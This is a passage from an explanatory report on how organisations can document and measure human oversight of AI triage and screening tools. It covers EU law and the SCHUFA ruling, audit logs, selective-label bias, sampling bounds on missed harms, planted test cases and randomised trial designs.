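| Payment-fraud detection | No, under the exception | – |
| Security alert triage | Usually not | – |

The duties for screening software could still change. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new provision that lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equal protection. The provision does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the software. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

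### When a score becomes the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many systems that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The recitals mention monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which laws may authorise automated decisions.

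An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited this approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a lender refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender might be unable to explain how the agency had calculated the score.

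The same reasoning could apply to a bank whose analysts almost always block an account when its fraud score is high. The score might count as the decision even though an analyst blocks the account. But the judgment concerned credit scores, and "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, so a high rate of agreement alone wouldn't establish that the score was the decision.

Article 22 protects the person a decision affects, so in fraud work it mainly helps customers who suffer false alarms. It would do little for the hospital's patients, because closing a security alert isn't normally a decision about them. They would have to rely on other rules, such as the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data secure. But in breast screening, when software clears a woman's images and no one reads them, the decision not to call her back is about her and could seriously affect her health, so Article 22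 might well apply.

### Records that show a real review

Even where the law requires human oversight, a name in a log doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the case. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart shows who was responsible for oversight, but it doesn't show whether they had the time or authority to carry it out.

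For each alert, useful records would show:

- the machine's verdict, score and evidence exactly as the analyst saw them, and the version of the model that produced them
- which evidence the analyst opened and which searches the analyst ran, with times
- the analyst's decision and reason, stored before anyone knew the outcome
- any override, and whether a supervisor later reversed it

Software can collect most of this automatically, so it needn't slow the analyst down. In the hospital example, the log would show that the agent had searched the wrong machine. It would also show whether the mistake was visible in the agent's summary and whether the analyst opened the evidence behind that summary.

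Closing 40 alerts in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each, would cast doubt on an analyst's reviews, and the log might also show that the analyst opened no evidence. But a long review doesn't prove care, because an analyst can leave an alert open while doing something else. A written reason can also be copied from the machine's report. The analyst's searches are better evidence because they show what the analyst could have found.

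Records of individual alerts would not show the manager's role, so the hospital should also record who set the cut-off, what evidence they used, who objected, and how many alerts and analysts there were on each shift. Internal memos and minutes of this kind were among the evidence in the U.S. Bank case.

The file should also include the instructions for using the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, how far the overseer followed those instructions will matter. If the instructions required analysts to check every affected machine but the manager allowed 90 seconds, the records would show that the analyst could not have met both requirements.

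Organisations also need to keep these records long enough. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, an unofficial guide to the Act. That minimum may be too short for triage. An intruder can stay hidden for longer, and an interval cancer may be found as late as two years after screening. A screening programme that deleted its logs after six months could then not show what the radiologist saw.

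## How to measure whether errors are caught

Even complete records of how analysts reviewed alerts don't show how many attacks they missed. When a SOC escalates an alert, someone investigates and usually learns whether it was real. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. If it was an attack, the records will still list it as a false alarm.

### What ordinary records leave out

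Payment fraud has the opposite gap. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that a purchase can be confirmed as fraudulent only if nobody declined it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a true label.

The cases people check are not a random sample. In Leitão and colleagues' example, fraud analysts see about 5% of purchases, mostly those the model is least sure about, so their error rate on that 5% may not apply to the rest. Adjusting for recorded differences between cases may not solve the problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the person deciding may use information that isn't in the records. For example, an analyst might reopen an alert because a colleague mentioned something odd.

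In medicine, the resulting error is called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In it, 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only one in ten people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found suggest about 50 in that group. The same adjustment gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans, so recall is about 57%.

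In a simulation, researchers know which events are attacks, so they can count the ones that triage misses. In a simulation reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed alerts and closed about 90% of the false alarms. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose displayed evidence included an attack, which left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert in the queue. A real SOC would notice the shorter queue immediately but might never learn that it had missed those attacks.

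### Why agreement is not accuracy

If 1% of alerts are real attacks, software that closes every alert is right 99% of the time and catches no attacks. If analysts escalate 1% of alerts, the software also agrees with them 99% of the time. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is split by verdict.

Agreement can also rise because people follow the machine. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge deciding on bail saw a risk-assessment recommendation. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75% after seeing it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change.

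A reported agreement rate can leave unclear how many verdicts it covers. In August 2026, Stellar Cyber, which sells security software, announced that its triage tool had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time. The company said the tool had analysed 138,475 alerts in customer trials, closing 64% as false positives and escalating 15%, which would be about 88,600 closures and 20,800 escalations. But Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* gives 8,047 closures, also described as 64% of all verdicts, and 1,875 escalations. Those counts imply only about 12,600 verdicts. Perhaps most of the alerts never received a verdict, but neither account explains the difference.

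It is also unclear what counted as agreement. According to Stellar Cyber's product manual, *Alert Auto Triage*, analysts can see the tool's verdict and override it. The manual recommends prioritising alerts marked "True Positive" or "Inconclusive", but also advises regular review of false positives. If closures that no analyst opened counted as agreement, the figure could be high despite many errors. Suppose analysts opened a tenth of the 8,047 closures and overturned 3% of those. That would be 24 disagreements, or 99.7% agreement across all the closures. But if the unopened closures were wrong at the same rate, about 240 of the 8,047 would be wrong.

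Stellar Cyber calls the study independent, but the findings come from end-of-trial reports. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* describes these reports as submitted by customers, while the site's other article describes them as received by customers. A buyer would need to know who wrote them, how many closed alerts analysts opened, and how many real attacks the tool closed.

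### Random samples of closed cases

The most direct way to find missed harms is to investigate a random sample of closures. If a share r of closures are harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If reviewers find no missed harms in 3,000 checks, the true rate of missed harms could still be about 0.1%. If the SOC closed 200,000 alerts, up to 200 of them could be missed harms.

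| Missed harms found in 3,000 checks | Best estimate among 200,000 closures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 67 | about 320 |
| 3 | 200 | about 520 |
| 10 | 667 | about 1,130 |

Whether 200 missed harms is a lot depends on how many the SOC caught. If it caught 300 over the same period, a sample with no misses would be consistent with a recall anywhere from 60% to 100%.

Sampling works poorly when harms are very rare. At the supercomputing centre, about 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, which would be about 20 in 200,000 alerts. If software closed all 200,000, an audit of 3,000 would still have a 74% chance of finding no misses. Reducing the upper bound on misses from 200 to 20 would take about 30,000 checks, or 6,000 hours at 12 minutes each.

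#### Weighting by tier

A SOC can find more missed harms for the same effort by checking a larger share of the closures just below the cut-off. It then has to weight the results by the size of each tier.

| Tier | Closures | Checked | Missed harms found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 20,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 80 |
| Far below the cut-off | 180,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

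Ignoring the tiers would give an estimate of 400 missed harms instead of 80, because the riskier tier makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the closures. The sample from the lower tier contained no misses, but that result is compatible with up to 360 missed harms in that tier. Each alert checked there represents 120 closures, so one miss would raise the total estimate from 80 to 200.

Cronin and Vickers show how unstable such estimates can be. In their scan example, recall would be 100% if no cancers were found among the 40 biopsied people with normal scans, 87% if one were found, and 77% if two were found. They also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after correction, but would have reported 70% if the test had missed a single case.

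The sample must include cases from every tier. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) note in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that neither people's nor machines' accuracy can be assessed on cases without true labels. For example, U.S. Bank's tests just below its alert limits could not show what lay further down.

#### What the sample can still miss

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every harm. If the auditor recognises only half, the upper bound doubles to 400. Auditors therefore need more time and evidence than ordinary triage allows, and they shouldn't know who or what closed the alert.

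A sample of alerts is also more likely to include attacks that raised many alerts. If all 1,101 alerts from the database break-in had been among the 200,000 closures, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly have included some of them. An attack that raised one alert would have a 1.5% chance of appearing. A SOC can reduce this imbalance by grouping related alerts before sampling, but an attack that raises few alerts will still be hard to find.

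### Planted errors

A SOC can measure how often analysts catch errors without waiting for rare harms by planting cases with known answers. It inserts a harmful case that the machine has labelled harmless, or the reverse, and counts how often analysts correct the label, as in the phishing trial. If ten analysts each get one harmful case labelled harmless per day, the SOC has 200 results after 20 working days. An interception rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, before allowing for differences between analysts.

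This measures how well people catch the machine's errors. The SOC needs a separate estimate, from sampling or another source, of how often the machine makes them. If the machine misses 20% of harms and analysts catch half of those, 10% of harms get through, plus any that the machine flagged and an analyst dismissed.

The planted case should enter the workflow before the automatic closure step. Putting it directly into an analyst's queue would measure the analyst's skill but overstate how well the workflow catches errors, because the software might have closed the case before an analyst saw it.

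Planted cases must also resemble the machine's real mistakes. ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts are almost all scans, so perfect results on a similar set would be little evidence that attacks using stolen passwords are caught. Real errors that investigators discovered later make better test cases, although they exclude attacks that nobody has yet recognised.

Planting test attacks among real alerts can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. If an analyst reads 50 alerts a day at a 1% base rate, one planted attack a day raises the share of attacks to about 3%. Because of the prevalence effect, analysts may then become more willing to escalate. Planting fewer cases over a longer period reduces this problem. Someone outside the shift should also keep a list of the planted cases, so that a colleague doesn't disconnect a working server when an analyst correctly escalates one.

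### A second reading without the machine's verdict

Another method is to have a second analyst judge a random selection of alerts without seeing the machine's verdict or the first analyst's decision. This can reveal errors that the first analyst made because of the verdict. It takes a lot of time. If ten analysts are at 80% utilisation, rereading a fifth of all alerts would take them to 96%.

The overlap between two readings can also help estimate how many harms both missed. If the readings are independent,

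total harms = (harms found by A × harms found by B) / harms found by both.

If two analysts each find 40 harms, and both found 32 of the same ones, the estimated total is 50. Together they found 48, so they missed about two.

The estimate is too low when both analysts struggle with the same cases. In the earlier example of easy and hard harms, each checker missed 10% of harms, and both missed the same 3.6%. Out of 1,000 harms, each would find 900, and about 836 of these would be found by both. The formula would estimate that five harms remained undiscovered, but the true number would be about 36.

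When two analysts disagree about a case, a more experienced investigator with access to further evidence should settle it. That investigator should also check some of the cases on which the analysts agreed, since any harms that both missed will be among those.

### Follow-up of later harm

Some missed harms come to light later, such as when a customer disputes a payment or a woman is diagnosed with cancer between screenings, the outcome that MASAI counted. Follow-up can cover every case without extra review, and it measures harm that occurred. But the results may arrive months after the software has changed, and a thief who quietly copies files may never be discovered.

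Checking positive and negative cases in different ways can also make a system look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for blood clots as an example. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test, and the researchers relied on later follow-up for the other 74. A scan that missed a clot would have counted as a correct negative if the clot caused no further trouble. In a SOC, "no incident reported within 90 days" would be a similarly weak test of whether an alert was closed correctly.

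Follow-up is more useful when cases are randomly assigned to two workflows. For example, a bank could randomly assign half of 20,000 suspicious payments to analysts with AI advice and half to analysts without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that evaluators can then measure the difference between the two workflows' error rates, even if neither rate is known.

| | Without advice | With advice |
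|---|---|---|
| Payments released | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| Released payments later found to be fraudulent | 100 | 80 |
| Released payments that were legitimate | 7,900 | 8,120 |

Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of legitimate payments. The group with advice released 220 more of them, so it must have wrongly blocked about 220 fewer. It also released 20 fewer fraudulent payments. The bank can estimate both differences without knowing how many blocked payments were fraudulent.

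This works only if customers report nearly all the fraud among released payments and if the advice affects the outcome only through the analyst's decision. A SOC rarely learns whether the alerts it closed were real threats, so it would still have to investigate a random sample from each workflow.

### A randomised trial of the whole workflow

To find out whether a tool improves triage, a SOC should compare the complete workflow with and without it over the same period. The tool should also process the control cases, but with its verdicts hidden from analysts. Researchers can then see how analysts handle the same kinds of cases the tool gets wrong when they haven't seen its verdicts.

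#### Choosing what to randomise

| Unit assigned at random | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Many comparisons, with every analyst in both groups | Habits formed with the tool affect work without it |
| Analyst | Habits develop separately | Few analysts, who may share one queue |
| Shift | Groups work at different times | Backlogs and habits carry over |
| Site | Staff and queues are separate | Few sites, which may differ greatly |

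A shared queue can hide the tool's effect. In the earlier staffing example, ten analysts had an average wait of about 2.5 minutes. Suppose a tool cuts their handling time from 12 minutes to 8 for a randomly chosen half of the alerts. The average wait falls to about half a minute for all alerts, because analysts become free sooner. Comparing the two groups would show no difference in waiting time, although the tool had cut it by about 80%. The comparison can also miss delays the tool causes, if its extra escalations slow tier 2's work on control cases.

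Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, study a related problem in a programme that contacts tuberculosis patients in Kenya who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. Adding patients to such a trial without adding staff makes everyone wait longer, which can shrink the benefit and eventually make it harder to detect. A triage trial that gave analysts too many alerts could make a useful tool appear useless. Boutilier and colleagues recommend publishing service levels with the results. For a SOC, that means utilisation, waiting times and the share of alerts left unread in each group.

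Separate queues and separate tier 2 staff would prevent most of this interference. If that isn't possible, the SOC could randomise blocks of several days and leave time between them to clear any backlog.

#### Outcomes and acceptable loss

A trial should count missed harms and false alarms separately, and measure the time from alert to action. The count of missed harms must include those in cases the machine closed without human review. The phishing trial's productivity measure left these cases out.

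Before the trial, the SOC should state how much recall it would give up to save time, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers. With a margin of 5 points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in recall must lie above −5 points. The margin should depend on how serious a missed harm would be. If a SOC faces 200 serious attacks a year, a 5-point loss means missing ten more of them each year.

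For independent cases and equal groups, the number of harmful cases needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × R × (1 − R) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / m²,

where R is the expected recall in both groups and m is the margin. This gives an 80% chance of passing if the tool really has no effect on recall. With a recall of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is about 1,000. The total number of cases depends on the base rate.

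| Base rate | Cases per group, 10-point margin | Cases per group, 5-point margin | Cases per group, 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25,000 | 100,000 | 280,000 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| 0.01% | 2.5 million | 10 million | 28 million |

According to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, the supercomputing centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, so collecting two groups of 10 million would take from five months to more than two years. The researchers would also need to know which alerts were harmful.

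Planted attacks make the trial more practical, because ten analysts who each read one a day would judge 2,000 in 200 working days. But if the SOC randomises analysts, 200 results from one person are less informative than 200 from different people. The usual adjustment divides the total by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of results per analyst and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between analysts. If ρ is 2%, 2,000 results from ten analysts are equivalent to only about 400 independent ones, while 2,000 from 100 analysts are equivalent to about 1,450. Several SOCs may therefore need to run the trial together to include enough analysts.

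#### Giving habits time to change

Analysts may trust a tool more as they get used to it, or learn when to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose trials in which some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered times.

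Suppose a six-month trial produced the following results in its final month.

| Analysts | Recall |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80% |
| Have just received it | 86% |
| Have had it throughout | 76% |
| Have just lost it after five months | 74% |

The tool raises recall by 6 points at first, but recall then falls by 10 points as analysts get used to it, for a net loss of 4. Analysts who lose the tool also do 6 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that their skills have declined. A one-month trial might have shown only the initial gain.

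Randomising individual cases could give the wrong answer here. If every analyst used the tool on half of their alerts, and this caused half of each decline that full use would cause, recall would be 81% with the tool and 77% without it. The trial would show a 4-point gain, even though full adoption would cause a 4-point loss. Wang and Baiocchi prove that randomising by case gives a biased estimate whenever results steadily improve or worsen with exposure.

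The staggered design needs more people. A six-month version with monthly changes has 12 different schedules, so it needs at least 12 analysts, and many more for precise estimates. It also assumes that one analyst's results don't depend on whether a colleague has the tool, which would be false if they shared a queue. The tool must stay the same throughout, because if the vendor replaces the underlying model in month three, the trial can no longer separate changes in the analysts from changes in the software.
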